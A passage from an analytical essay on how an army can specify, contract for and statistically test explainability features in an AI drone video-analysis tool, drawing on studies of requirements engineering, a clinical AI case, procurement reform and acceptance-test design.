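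This is strong evidence against a universal law, but much weaker evidence about military drones, because the projects were small and short, with a median of six people and 61 days. All of them used the same development method, which involves frequent checking, and the teams had removed 44 per cent of the mistakes before anyone began to code. Only two projects are listed as embedded systems, meaning software built into a device. The data also stops at delivery, the point at which Boehm and Basili put their factor of 100. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies reported steep rises well before delivery, so some sign of them should have appeared. That's a fair point about software, but it doesn't address hardware costs, such as those of recalling 200 drones to fit new processors.

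In one military case in their review, a team building a million-line missile defence system found that design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to the code or tests, and that costs rose slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the team removing the biggest architectural risks early. He and Basili seem to use the same system as their example of good architecture. If they are right, early work on a few structural decisions makes everything else cheap to change.

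### When it pays to wait

The size of the ratio matters because the army doesn't know which explanations it will need. Suppose adding a feature at the start costs £10,000, adding it later costs *r* times as much, and the chance that anyone will need it is *p*. Waiting costs *p* × *r* × £10,000 on average, so adding the feature at the start is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than 1/*r*.

If adding a feature later costs 100 times as much as including it at the start, which is Boehm's ratio, it pays to include anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being needed. At 5 to 1 the chance has to exceed 20 per cent, and at 2 to 1 it has to exceed 50 per cent. For example, a one-line summary for the commander might cost £10,000 to include now and have a 30 per cent chance of proving useful. At 5 to 1, waiting would cost £15,000 on average, so the army should include it now. At 2 to 1, waiting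 would cost £6,000 on average, so the army should wait.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including the harm done while the feature is missing, but it explains why people who believe in a steep curve write long lists of requirements while others prefer to start building. The research applies far better to some of the drone tool's features than to others.

| What the army left out | What adding it later mostly involves | Closest evidence on the cost |
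|---|---|---|
| A line of text on the analyst's screen | A small software change | Menzies and colleagues: little or no penalty before delivery |
| Room for a caution in messages to the commander | Software changes at both ends | Boehm and Basili: good architecture keeps the cost down |
| A readable model | Labelling, retraining and retesting | None in these studies |
| Computing power on the drone | New hardware | Stecklein and colleagues: potentially very expensive |
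| Notes on the training footage, or a log of past boxes | Often nothing can be done | None, because the information no longer exists |
| Rights to the footage and old models | Bargaining with one supplier | None in these studies |

The dispute is mainly about the display, which is the feature people usually picture when they talk about explainable AI. An army could accept everything Menzies and colleagues found and still have good reason to require a log from the first day. A log is cheap, the army is fairly likely to need it over the life of a military system, and entries that were never recorded can't be recovered later.

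The studies also measured the repair of mistakes, whereas a new kind of explanation that nobody had asked for is an addition. There may be no way to make such an addition as quickly as correcting a wrong line in a specification.

### Nine infants and a graph

The argument for early requirements also assumes that somebody knows what to require. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team that was trying to find out what explanations hospital clinicians needed. The team had a trained model that estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists normally can't diagnose it confidently until the child is one or two. They rely heavily on experience, and one described the process as a "gut feeling".

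Developers first tried to explain the finished model with the usual technical methods and found this extremely difficult. They then asked the clinicians what explanations would make them trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when the developers showed them mock-ups. The clinicians had little experience of AI and were focused on their patients.

So the team built a version that gave a risk score without an explanation, hoping the clinicians would start asking questions. The hospital allowed the team to show the score only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. For the first infant, the score was 1 per cent, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. For the second, the score was again 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child. One of them, whom the study calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the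 video.

During three days of observation at the clinic, the researchers and developers also saw the clinicians settle a disagreement with hardly any verbal explanation. One of them replayed the same ten seconds of video three times, pointing at the screen, until her two colleagues saw what she saw.

By the third infant, the team had a graph of the model's risk score for every five seconds of video. The overall score was 8 per cent, and the graph rose near the end. Hanne went straight to that part, saw a clenched fist, and judged it probably a coincidence because there were no other signs. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," she said.

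Infant 8 was the real test, because the model put the risk at 76 per cent and the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

If the developers had written the explainability requirement at the start, they would probably have specified the wrong thing. They assumed clinicians would want technical explanations of the model's inner workings, and several later said they had projected their own wishes onto the users. A supplier could have fully met that requirement and delivered something the clinic had no use for.

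Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the ability to check a prediction against one's own judgement is not an optional extra that a team can add later. This seems at odds with their own case, in which the team added the graph to a finished model. The team could do this because the hospital had the videos and the software could score short pieces of them. If only the final score had been on file, the clinicians would have had nothing to replay. However, the failed attempt to explain the finished model supports the view that the type of model matters early.

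The case also has clear limits as a guide for an army. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants. It recorded whether the clinicians were willing to use the predictions but did not test whether the clinicians made better decisions with them. Two of the study's authors were also informants, although the other two collected and analysed the data. The hospital and the university may profit if the system is sold.

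The clinicians could also rewatch a clip as often as they liked, whereas the video analyst has seconds. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of checking slows people down and warn that it can create an illusion of understanding. A clinician who sees a clenched fist where the graph rises may conclude that the model reasons as she does, when it may have responded to something else. An analyst who finds a gun barrel under a bright patch on a heat map could make the same mistake.

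The professionals Hoffman's team interviewed, who had more experience of AI, could say what they wanted to know but mostly couldn't say how a screen should show it. Perhaps interviews with experienced people are enough to decide what an explanation should cover, but deciding its form requires a working version. Two small studies can't establish this, but they suggest leaving requirements about form open at the start.

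### Exquisite systems that nobody uses

Another objection comes from experience with military procurement. Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defence official, argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that the US system favours "exquisite requirements", long timetables and avoiding risk, and so produces expensive systems that troops don't use. His examples include logistics software that worked in theory but failed in the field, and radios that overheated after passing every laboratory test.

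He thinks the Pentagon could define trustworthy AI in three ways. Engineers would emphasise technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering. Lawyers and compliance officers would emphasise explainability and human involvement, which he thinks would do more to ensure somebody takes the blame than to win wars. Operators would judge a system by whether people adopt it, and he wants their definition to come first. He would ask whether the system works with a poor connection, reduces mental effort, fits in with other equipment without requiring an engineering degree, and fails gracefully.

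An explainability requirement set at the start could make a tool worse, even if it is explicit and testable. For example, an army's specification for a drone video tool might demand a heat map, three similar training images and a written reason for every box the tool draws. The supplier could deliver all of these and pass the test, only for the analyst to turn the explanations off in the first week because they cover half the video.

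His alternative also has a weakness, since adoption shows that people use a tool but not that they use it well. In the convoy experiment, the display that led to the best decisions was also the least trusted on average. The army also can't judge from an analyst's confidence whether an investigator will have any records, since the analyst may never look at them.

Explanations are useful to operators as well as lawyers. To judge whether a system fails gracefully, an operator has to be able to notice that it is failing, and a warning about unfamiliar scenes can help.

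Plummer's remedies are also less opposed to early requirements than his complaint suggests. He points out that American AI programmes can currently pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system can move into production or use, with assessments early on and again as the system develops. That is itself a requirement set at the start, though it only settles who must be satisfied and when, and the screen can still be designed during development.

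### Buying in short cycles

Procurement reform is making the traditional start of a programme harder to identify. The UK's Integrated Procurement Model, which the Ministry of Defence adopted in February 2024, sets a maximum of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Goussac and Boulanin report that the model defaults to spiral development, which means delivering a minimum usable version quickly and improving it with experience. Boehm developed the spiral approach in the 1980s because building complex software in one fixed sequence worked badly. Although he is the person most associated with the cost of late changes, he evidently didn't think the solution was to settle everything at the start.

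The British model adds expert checks at the start of programmes but leaves unclear how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI fit into the faster timetable. Those commitments still apply, since JSP 936 requires compliance from the outset. The ministry can meet them on the faster timetable if the first usable version includes whatever can't wait. Suppose the army receives the drone tool after nine months and plans to add logging in the second version, nine months later. If the unit fires on the harvester in month 12, logging will arrive six months too late to record it.

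The US has gone further in favour of speed. Its Replicator initiative, which began in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and the Pentagon announced the first batch in May 2024. The initiative used a type of agreement that avoids the usual federal purchasing rules, so that the military could quickly try companies' existing products. In January 2026, the Secretary of War ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In 2022, the Pentagon had called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do when a system can't meet the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how such guidance would work on these short timetables.

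When an army buys a finished product, the supplier has already chosen the model, kept or lost its notes on the training footage, and designed the screen. A detailed specification can't change any of that, but the army can still use it to choose between products. It could ask each company whether the tool keeps a log, what the developer knows about the training footage, and whether the army may keep old versions. Ukrainian units can choose from more than 1,000 products in their online market. If each listing gave this information in the same format, a unit in a hurry could compare tools without running its own procurement exercise.

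When an army buys a product it had no influence in designing, the start is the moment before it commits its money, whatever stage the technology has reached. Rights and records matter more in that case because the army needs another way to find out what it has bought. But its power to refuse a product depends on the alternatives. If every product on the market lacks a log, an army that needs the tool next month will probably buy one anyway and ask for the log in the next update.

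One risk of working closely with suppliers, Goussac and Boulanin warn, is that industry may end up shaping military requirements. For example, a company whose tool already produces heat maps has an interest in persuading the army that its analysts need them.

### Fixing some things and leaving others open

A middle position is to settle a few things at the start and leave the form of the explanation to trials with users. For the drone tool, the army would first decide:

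- *Roles.* The analyst, the commander, the legal adviser, the maintainer, the investigator and the instructor all need something from the tool.
- *Decisions.* The analyst decides whether to report a box, for example, and the commander decides whether the report is a good enough basis for acting.
- *Records.* The supplier keeps notes on the training footage and old versions of the model, and the tool logs each box with the analyst's response.
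- *The test.* Analysts judge recorded footage with and without the explanations, and the army counts their correct decisions.

Analysts would try several versions of the display before the army decided what to show them. The options would be a heat map, a similar picture, a short caution, or nothing for most boxes, and the army would keep whichever helped.

This fits most of the evidence. The hospital team knew from the start who its users were and what they had to decide, and it had the videos, but it learned only in the clinic which form of explanation was useful. On the missile defence system, early attention to the architecture apparently kept later changes cheap. Plummer's operators would judge the tool repeatedly while the supplier could still change it. A test agreed in advance makes it harder for the army to assume without checking, as it did with Patriot, that operators will make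 up for the system's errors.

The hardware limits the kind of explanation a system can provide. If the trials show that analysts need a detailed heat map within two seconds, but the drone's processor takes 20, the choice of hardware has already ruled out the explanation they need. The army therefore has to add spare computing power and the rights to modify and test the model to the list. Spare computing power adds weight and shortens battery life, and a very small drone may not have room for any. In that case, the army would do better to test rough versions of the likely displays on a desktop computer before the engineers settle the hardware. The analysts could watch recorded video with explanations prepared overnight, which would be enough to show whether a two-second heat map is worth the added weight and battery use.

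The type of model is expensive to change later, which is a reason to specify it at the start, but the right choice depends on how both kinds perform on the army's footage. The army could ask bidders for that comparison before it signs a contract, though it might have to pay them for the work.

Roles and decisions can also change. A tool that an army buys for surveillance may later cue targets for an armed drone. The analyst's mistakes then matter more, and different rules apply. The early list of requirements needs a review date, and any change of use should also trigger a review.

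The contract is probably the hardest part in practice. A supplier can price a log, but not "whatever the analysts turn out to need". The army could pay for a fixed number of trial rounds, say three two-week rounds with ten analysts, and set aside money for the changes that follow. The supplier then knows how much work it is agreeing to, and the army avoids paying for a display it hasn't tried.

No study discussed here compared programmes that set some requirements early and the rest later with programmes that set them all early or all later. The support for this middle position is inferred from evidence from a hospital, a collection of software projects and the views of people who know military procurement. The support is strongest for its cheapest parts, the log and the notes on training footage, because they're worth having even if the trials later show that analysts do best with no explanation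 on the screen.

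## How to write and test a requirement

An army that wants a log, notes on the training footage and a test with its own analysts still has to write these as requirements that a supplier can build to. Professional engineers find that hard. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (RE means requirements engineering), Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud as they collected, wrote and checked explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature. The practitioners disagreed about what an explanation was, and in brainstorming they drifted towards familiar system properties. When they wrote requirements down, they weren't sure how anyone could verify them. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anybody. The results are preliminary and come from one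 company, but the disagreement about what an explanation was could easily have led to requirements that were hard to test.

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a guideline with ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement. The researchers chose the properties by screening 70 papers, interviewing three developers and surveying 20 practitioners. For example, a requirement should be verifiable by an objective test and cover only one thing. It should also be complete, so that a reader knows who acts, what triggers the explanation, what the system does and what should result.

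One of the weakest requirements in their trials was for explanations "to make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when an explanation should appear or how to tell whether it had worked.

Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off their list, although the practitioners ranked it highly, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what users need. For example, "The tool shall display a heat map within two seconds of drawing a box" would do well on most of the ten properties but might not help any users.

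Asking users directly can mislead too. Obaidi and colleagues cite research on a "why-not mentality", in which people agree that they want an explanation because they don't think of the drawbacks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends consulting representative samples of everyone with a stake in the system. *A Systematic Method to Understand Requirements for Explainable AI (XAI) Systems* (Hall, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-step method for working out what explanations people need, checking what existing techniques can supply and directing research at the gap. A US military project went through something like the first two stages.

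### A virtual junior analyst

US cyber protection teams defend military networks. Before a mission, a planner has to learn which systems matter, who has attacked them and what the attackers may do next. To find out how AI could help, researchers on a Pentagon-sponsored project read documents, watched people work and interviewed more than 20 team members and others involved. They kept hearing that there were petabytes of useful data that nobody had time to analyse.

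Two conversations shaped the idea. One expert suggested comparing past incidents with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to predict an attacker's next step. An instructor at the Army's intelligence school described how junior analysts gather the information and senior analysts brief a commander, who asks questions. The researchers gave the software the junior analyst's role and the planner the senior analyst's.

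They then adapted the three-level model by Chen's team (what, why and what next) to list what the software would take in, how it would reason and what the planner would need to see. Put as questions, the planner's needs were roughly these:

| The planner's question | What the software would have to supply |
|---|---|
| Why did you use these incident reports and not those? | How it matched the reports to the network, and which other systems it counted as similar |
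| Why is this weakness at the top of the list? | Whether the network has it, whether anyone has exploited it there, and whether the attackers now active tend to use it |
| Who is doing this, and what will they try next? | The techniques it found, set beside the known habits of each group |
| How sure are you? | Gaps in the data, its assumptions, and the chance that the attacker is hiding or deceiving it |

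The researchers showed mock-up screens to ten experts in three sessions. The experts consistently wanted to correct the software as well as question it, because network maps were often out of date and some incidents occurred at every system start-up and meant nothing. The video analyst might similarly want to tell the tool once she has recognised the harvester, so that it doesn't draw the same box on the next pass.

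It is less clear what the system could supply, because the researchers hadn't yet chosen the AI methods and worked with simulated incident reports, as the real ones were too sensitive. Their lists also contain no time limits or pass marks, so a tester couldn't use them yet. A testable version of one line might read: "When the tool names a likely attacker, it shall list the incident reports that led to the name. When the planner removes a report, it shall update the result within five seconds." The five-second limit is invented, but with a limit like this, a tester could time the update and fail the tool if it took too long.

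### Documents the supplier has to hand over

American defence contracts often include a Contract Data Requirements List, which sets out the documents a supplier must deliver. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, suggests what to add for AI. Nagy, a Navy research engineer, based his advice on a two-year project that mocked up the development of a system in which two robots deliver packages. He proposes five documents:

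- A *justification report* on why ordinary software won't do, and why the system needs as much autonomy as it has.
- A *best practices report* on whether the training data matches the mission.
- A *measurement report* with figures for the quality and quantity of that data.
- A *test readiness report* on who holds the test data and how the supplier tracks versions of the model.
- *Tables for missing and sparse data*, with the required figures, the permitted variation and the actual results.

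Nearly all of this concerns training data, and Nagy says little about explanations for operators. He comes closest when he asks how the design makes the interaction between person and machine observable, predictable and directable. An army that copied his list would get useful material for the commander and the investigator, but almost nothing about what an analyst's screen should show.

His distinction between missing and sparse data would help her, though. The true speed is missing if a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, whereas the data is sparse if a working radar detects nothing because nothing is there. On the drone tool, a dirty lens and an empty field can both produce a screen without boxes, and the analyst should be able to tell which one caused it.

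One of Nagy's measurements needs more caution. The army ranks features by how much they matter for recognising each type of object, and the developer checks how often each feature appears in the training data. A score out of ten measures how well the two rankings match. The drone tool could score well because its footage is full of gun barrels, but the footage is also full of mud, and the score wouldn't show which of the two the model had learned to use.

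### Trusting a partner's AI in a hurry

A research alliance of British and American government laboratories, companies and universities studied a harder version of the analyst's problem. In a quickly formed coalition, she may have to use another country's tool that she hasn't been trained on, in a place its developers never filmed. She would have no time to learn its faults from experience.

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argues that an AI tool should supply both an explanation and an estimate of its own uncertainty. In one example, a tool classifies an enemy vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several kinds of vehicle that way, so she doubts the classification. A second vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data. Here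 an explanation alone could mislead her, because the tool is comparing the vehicle with examples it doesn't resemble. With a warning of high uncertainty, she would know not to trust the classification.

A model's output can be uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the situation itself, as when a picture doesn't contain enough detail to tell two vehicles apart. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. An analyst might respond to aleatoric uncertainty by asking for a closer picture. If the uncertainty is epistemic, a closer picture may not help, and she would do better to rely on her own knowledge or a different sensor. A requirement for "a confidence score" would let the supplier combine the two kinds in one number.

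The paper is a perspective rather than an experiment, and its authors call the example somewhat contrived. The alliance's own summary, DAIS ITA's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, claims that the work provides high-level design requirements and a framework for testing. It also reports that users preferred similar examples as explanations for images, audio and sensor data. For text, they preferred LIME, a method that builds a simple surrogate model around one output. Preferences are a weak basis for a requirement because the most helpful display in the convoy experiment had the lowest usability score.

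### Source, depth and scope

A buyer also needs a way to specify the kind of explanation without naming a product. Sheh and Monteath propose three dimensions.

| Dimension | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| *Source*: where the explanation comes from | Post-hoc rationalisation: something observes the decision from outside and constructs a reason | Introspective: the reason comes from the process that made the decision |
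| *Depth*: how far back it goes | Attribute: how the model used what was in front of it | Model: also how training data and background knowledge produced the model |
| *Scope*: how much it covers | Justification: one decision or group of decisions | Teaching: how the system behaves more generally |

Attribute explanations can be divided further into those that identify the features the model used and those that describe how it used them. An overlay on the barn picture only identifies features, while the explanation "Barrel and tracks together count as a tank" also describes how the model used them.

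Their military example is an autonomous system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An attribute explanation would show which parts of the turtle mattered. The people in charge would also want a model explanation, because it might reveal where else the system will make the same mistake and how to fix it.

Under this scheme, printing every value inside a neural network technically counts as an introspective explanation, but it is useless. A decision tree can also be unreadable if it needs many small rules to approximate a simple diagonal boundary. The paper's references stop in 2018, so its claim that researchers neglect model and teaching explanations is about research up to that year. One passage swaps the labels for depth and scope, so a buyer who copies the terms should take them from the definitions.

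For the drone tool, the analyst needs an attribute explanation that justifies one box. An introspective source would be best, but a post-hoc overlay could be acceptable if it passed a faithfulness test on the army's own footage. Because the analyst reports possible targets, a true explanation should take priority over one she is likely to accept. Sheh and Monteath would sometimes reverse that priority for everyday service robots.

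The commander needs model depth and teaching scope, such as "trained mainly on open country, so expect mistakes in woodland". The investigator needs the most: an introspective source, model depth and both kinds of scope, because she must find out why the tool marked the harvester and which other objects it would mark for the same reason.

The error rate near trees fits none of the three dimensions. It describes how well the tool performs, so the contract has to require it separately. The same goes for a warning that a scene is unfamiliar.

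### Three requirements for one tool

Winikoff considers existing transparency standards too high-level to specify explainability, and offers a scoresheet for buyers to specify or assess it. A small programme can cover much of what it needs with a few fields. Tomsett and colleagues suggest starting from an old model of communication: who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect, plus the circumstances and the purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives a similar list. It defines an explanation as information that helps a typical member of a group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. It also separates the context of the event from the context of the explanation, which matters when an investigator asks about a box weeks after it appeared.

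The analyst's *role* is to watch the video. Her *decision* is whether to report a box, so her *question* is what set the tool off and whether it is usually right in places like this. The *time available* is ten seconds, which rules out a paragraph of text. The *content* is therefore a region of the picture, an error rate and perhaps a warning, and the *form* is an outline with a few words beside it. The army then decides what *record* to keep and what would count as *success*.

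The table does the same for all three people. Every figure in it is an illustration.

| Field | Analyst | Commander | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Report the box, reject it or ask for another look | Act on the report, wait or ask for more | What caused the error, and what has to change |
| Question | What set the tool off, and is it usually right here? | How often are reports like this wrong, and does anything else support this one? | What did the tool do, what did people see, and would it happen again? |
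| Time available | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 working days |
| Content | Region that raised the score most; share of boxes that are right in this terrain; warning if the scene is unfamiliar | The analyst's judgement; the tool's part in it; error rate for the terrain; independent sources, or "none" | Original frame, model version, explanation as displayed, messages, notes on the training footage |
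| Form | Outline on the picture and up to eight words | Three lines in the message | Searchable file and a working copy of the old model |
| Record kept | Frame, box, score, display, her response and its timing | Message as received, decision and time | All of the above, for five years |
| Measure of success | Analysts reject at least 80% of wrong boxes and accept at least 90% of right ones, within 10 seconds | For at least 90% of test messages, commanders correctly state the error rate and whether an independent source supports the report | An outside team regenerates the box, score and explanation for 50 out of 50 past boxes chosen at random |

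"The system shall be explainable" fills in none of these fields, so no test could prove a supplier wrong.

Each column still has to become several separate requirements. The analyst's might include these:

1. When the tool draws a box, it shall outline the region that contributed most to the score within one second.
2. When the terrain differs from the terrain in the training footage, it shall display "unfamiliar scene" beside the box.
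3. Analysts who have completed the agreed training shall reject at least 80 per cent of wrong boxes within ten seconds.
4. The same analysts shall accept at least 90 per cent of right boxes within ten seconds.

The supplier controls the first two directly, but a display could satisfy them without helping anyone. The last two measure whether it helps, but the supplier could blame the analysts for a bad result, so the contract needs both kinds. "Terrain" also needs a definition, such as a fixed list of types that the army's map already uses.

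The commander's measure is weaker than the analyst's because it tests whether he understood the message, and he could understand it and still decide badly. A test could score his decisions only in cases with an agreed right answer.

The error rate on the operator's screen needs its own check. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* recommends requiring suppliers to provide evidence of calibration. One common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the displayed percentage and the true one, where zero is perfect. Suppose the tool marks 60 boxes at 90 per cent and 54 are right, so the gap is zero. It marks another 40 at 70 per cent, but only 16 are right, or 40 per cent, so the gap is 30 points. The average over all 100 boxes is 12 points. An army could set a limit for each type of terrain, for example five points.

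### One acceptance test

Suppose the army tests the third requirement, that analysts reject at least 80 per cent of wrong boxes within ten seconds. The clock starts when the box appears, and a late or missing answer counts as a failure. The tester shows ten wrong boxes and the analysts reject nine.

Rejecting nine out of ten wrong boxes is weak evidence that analysts meet the requirement, even if the score is comfortably above the pass mark. Analysts whose true rejection rate was only 61 per cent would still reject nine or more out of ten in about one test in 20. That rate is the exact one-sided 95 per cent lower bound, meaning the lowest true rate reasonably consistent with the result. The table gives the same bound for other results.

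| Wrong boxes rejected | Share rejected | Lowest compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 14 of 14 | 100% | 81% |
| 86 of 100 | 86% | 79% |
| 87 of 100 | 87% | 80% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% |

A score of ten out of ten is not enough to demonstrate 80 per cent. With 100 wrong boxes, the pass mark is 87, and the contract should state that number to prevent arguments about statistics on the day of the test.

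The supplier could fairly object to this pass mark. If analysts using its tool truly reject 85 per cent of wrong boxes, the tool meets the requirement but would pass the test only about a third of the time. At a true rate of 90 per cent, it would pass nearly nine times in ten. A larger test would be less likely to fail a good tool, and both sides should agree on the size before they sign.

These calculations assume that every trial is independent, but trials by the same person aren't. If one analyst judges all 100 boxes, the army learns very little about how well her colleagues would do. She may have spotted one giveaway that works on dozens of boxes, or she may be unusually good.

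Using ten analysts with ten wrong boxes each is better but doesn't remove the problem. If nine analysts reject all ten wrong boxes and the tenth accepts all ten, the total is 90 rejections out of 100. But this amounts to nine successes among ten people, so the bound falls back to 61 per cent.

Most results lie in between. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of boxes per analyst and *ρ* is how alike one analyst's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (all the same). With ten boxes each and *ρ* at 0.2, the 100 trials count as about 36 independent trials, and a 90 per cent success rate has a bound of about 76 per cent, which would fail. With 50 analysts judging two boxes each, the trials would count as about 83, and the bound would be about 83 per cent. Adding analysts therefore helps more than giving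 the same few people extra boxes.

The pictures raise the same problem. If all ten analysts see the same ten boxes and they all misjudge the same harvester, the total is again 90 out of 100. The boxes should come from many flights, and different analysts should see different boxes.

### Right boxes count too

An analyst could score 100 out of 100 on this test by rejecting every box, without being useful. The fourth requirement is meant to detect this. If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, a sample with 100 wrong boxes will also contain about 400 right ones. Analysts would have to accept 371 of the right ones to demonstrate a true acceptance rate of at least 90 per cent.

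| Invented result | Wrong boxes rejected, out of 100 | Right boxes accepted, out of 400 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts reject everything | 100 | 0 | Fails |
| Display A | 90 | 340 | Fails on right boxes |
| Display B | 88 | 376 | Passes both |

A tester who looked only at wrong boxes would prefer display A, although analysts using it would miss 36 more real vehicles in every 400. The tester should also mix correct and wrong boxes at random, because an analyst who knows that the next ten are all wrong will reject them without looking.

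The scoring rules have to cover analysts who ask for another look instead of accepting or rejecting a box. One option is to count the request as a rejection. An analyst who always asks for a second look would then be marked correct when the box is wrong and incorrect when it is right. This seems fair, since the drone can't take a second look at everything.

At ten seconds a box, testing 500 boxes takes about 83 minutes of analysts' time, or just over eight minutes each if ten analysts split them. Most of the work is collecting 500 boxes for which the army knows what the object really was. The army should choose the analysts at random from the people who will use the tool, because a supplier would pick the best ones.

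Testers should also run the test with the explanations switched off, using similar boxes and different analysts. If analysts reject 86 wrong boxes without explanations and 88 with them, the tool has passed, but the explanations may have contributed little to the result.

### After an update

Updating an analyst's model can make her perform worse, even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports user studies in which people worked with an AI adviser, learned where it tended to make mistakes and then received an update. When the new version was more accurate but made different mistakes, the people and the AI together performed worse than with no update, because the people had to relearn when the AI was likely to be wrong.

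The drone tool could easily do this. In the earlier example of 100 boxes, the analyst made 88 correct decisions by rejecting all 20 boxes near trees. Now suppose an update cuts the tool's errors from 20 to ten, with two near trees and eight in the open. If she still rejects every box near trees, she correctly rejects two, wrongly rejects 18, and correctly accepts 72 of the 80 in the open. She makes 74 correct decisions, 14 fewer than before, even though the tool's accuracy has risen from 80 per cent to 90.

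The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce every change to the model and to show where the new version's errors differ from the old one's. The paper also describes a retraining method that discourages new mistakes but somewhat reduces accuracy. An army could ask for this method if its analysts have little time for training.

A full test after every update could take a lot of work. Twelve updates a year, each tested on 100 new wrong boxes, would require 1,200 in total. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, someone would have to establish what was really in 12,000 boxes to find them. It would take less work to run the old and new versions on the same footage first, without analysts. The analysts would repeat the test only if the error rate in any terrain moved by more than five points or the display changed. The five-point threshold is another illustration and would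 need checking against a few full tests.

The army should also be able to return to the previous version of the model and its training data. It could do so by following Nagy's advice on tracking versions.

### Explanations that help the enemy

If a captured screen shows that the tool looks for barrels, enemy crews will cover their barrels. A counterfactual is even more useful to them, since it comes close to showing them how to camouflage a vehicle. The error rates that the commander needs would show the enemy that woodland is a good place to hide vehicles. Notes on the training footage could reveal where the army has flown and what it has filmed.

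In the Daimler Truck study, too, practitioners who checked requirements against regulations found a conflict between transparency and confidentiality. Nagy describes a related trade-off in the model itself. A phone that doesn't recognise its owner in a headband is annoying, but training it to accept more variation may make it easier for other people to fool. He wants developers to analyse this trade-off formally.

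The army can limit the damage by choosing where to keep each explanation. The analyst's screen near the front could show "doubtful near trees" without the figures behind it. The full error table and the counterfactuals could stay at a secure base, where the maintainer and the investigator can use them. The army has to run the acceptance test on the version that analysts will see, because a supplier that passes with a detailed overlay might not pass with a censored one.

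The army could also test a secrecy requirement by giving two teams the same vehicles, nets and paint and asking them to avoid detection. Only one team would see the tool's explanations. If that team hides 45 out of 100 vehicles and the other hides 20, the explanations reveal a great deal about how to avoid detection. A contract could limit this difference, although the result would depend heavily on how clever the teams were.

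### Suppliers who build to the test

A supplier that has seen the test footage can train the model on it, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Nagy recommends that the buyer select test data at random before any developer uses it, and that testing take priority when real data is scarce. He suggests using a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared record, to track who has had access. For a single drone tool, an encrypted drive in the army's safe with a signed access list might work just as well.

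If the supplier can take the test as often as it likes, a poor tool can eventually pass by luck, even if the footage is kept secret. Suppose analysts using a tool truly reject just under 80 per cent of wrong boxes, so the tool should fail. With a pass mark of 87 out of 100, it will still pass almost 5 per cent of the time. If the supplier submits ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is more than a third. The contract should limit the number of attempts and require new footage for each.

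The supplier can also make the test easier. Suppose a tool draws 100 wrong boxes that are hard to spot, and analysts reject 60 of them. The supplier then lowers the tool's threshold, which adds 150 obviously wrong boxes around cows and haystacks. Analysts reject all of these, bringing the total to 210 of 250, or 84 per cent. The result now exceeds the requirement, although the tool is worse and analysts still accept the 40 dangerous boxes. To prevent this, the army needs a separate limit on wrong boxes per hour of video and a fixed share of difficult cases in the test, such as farm machinery half under trees.
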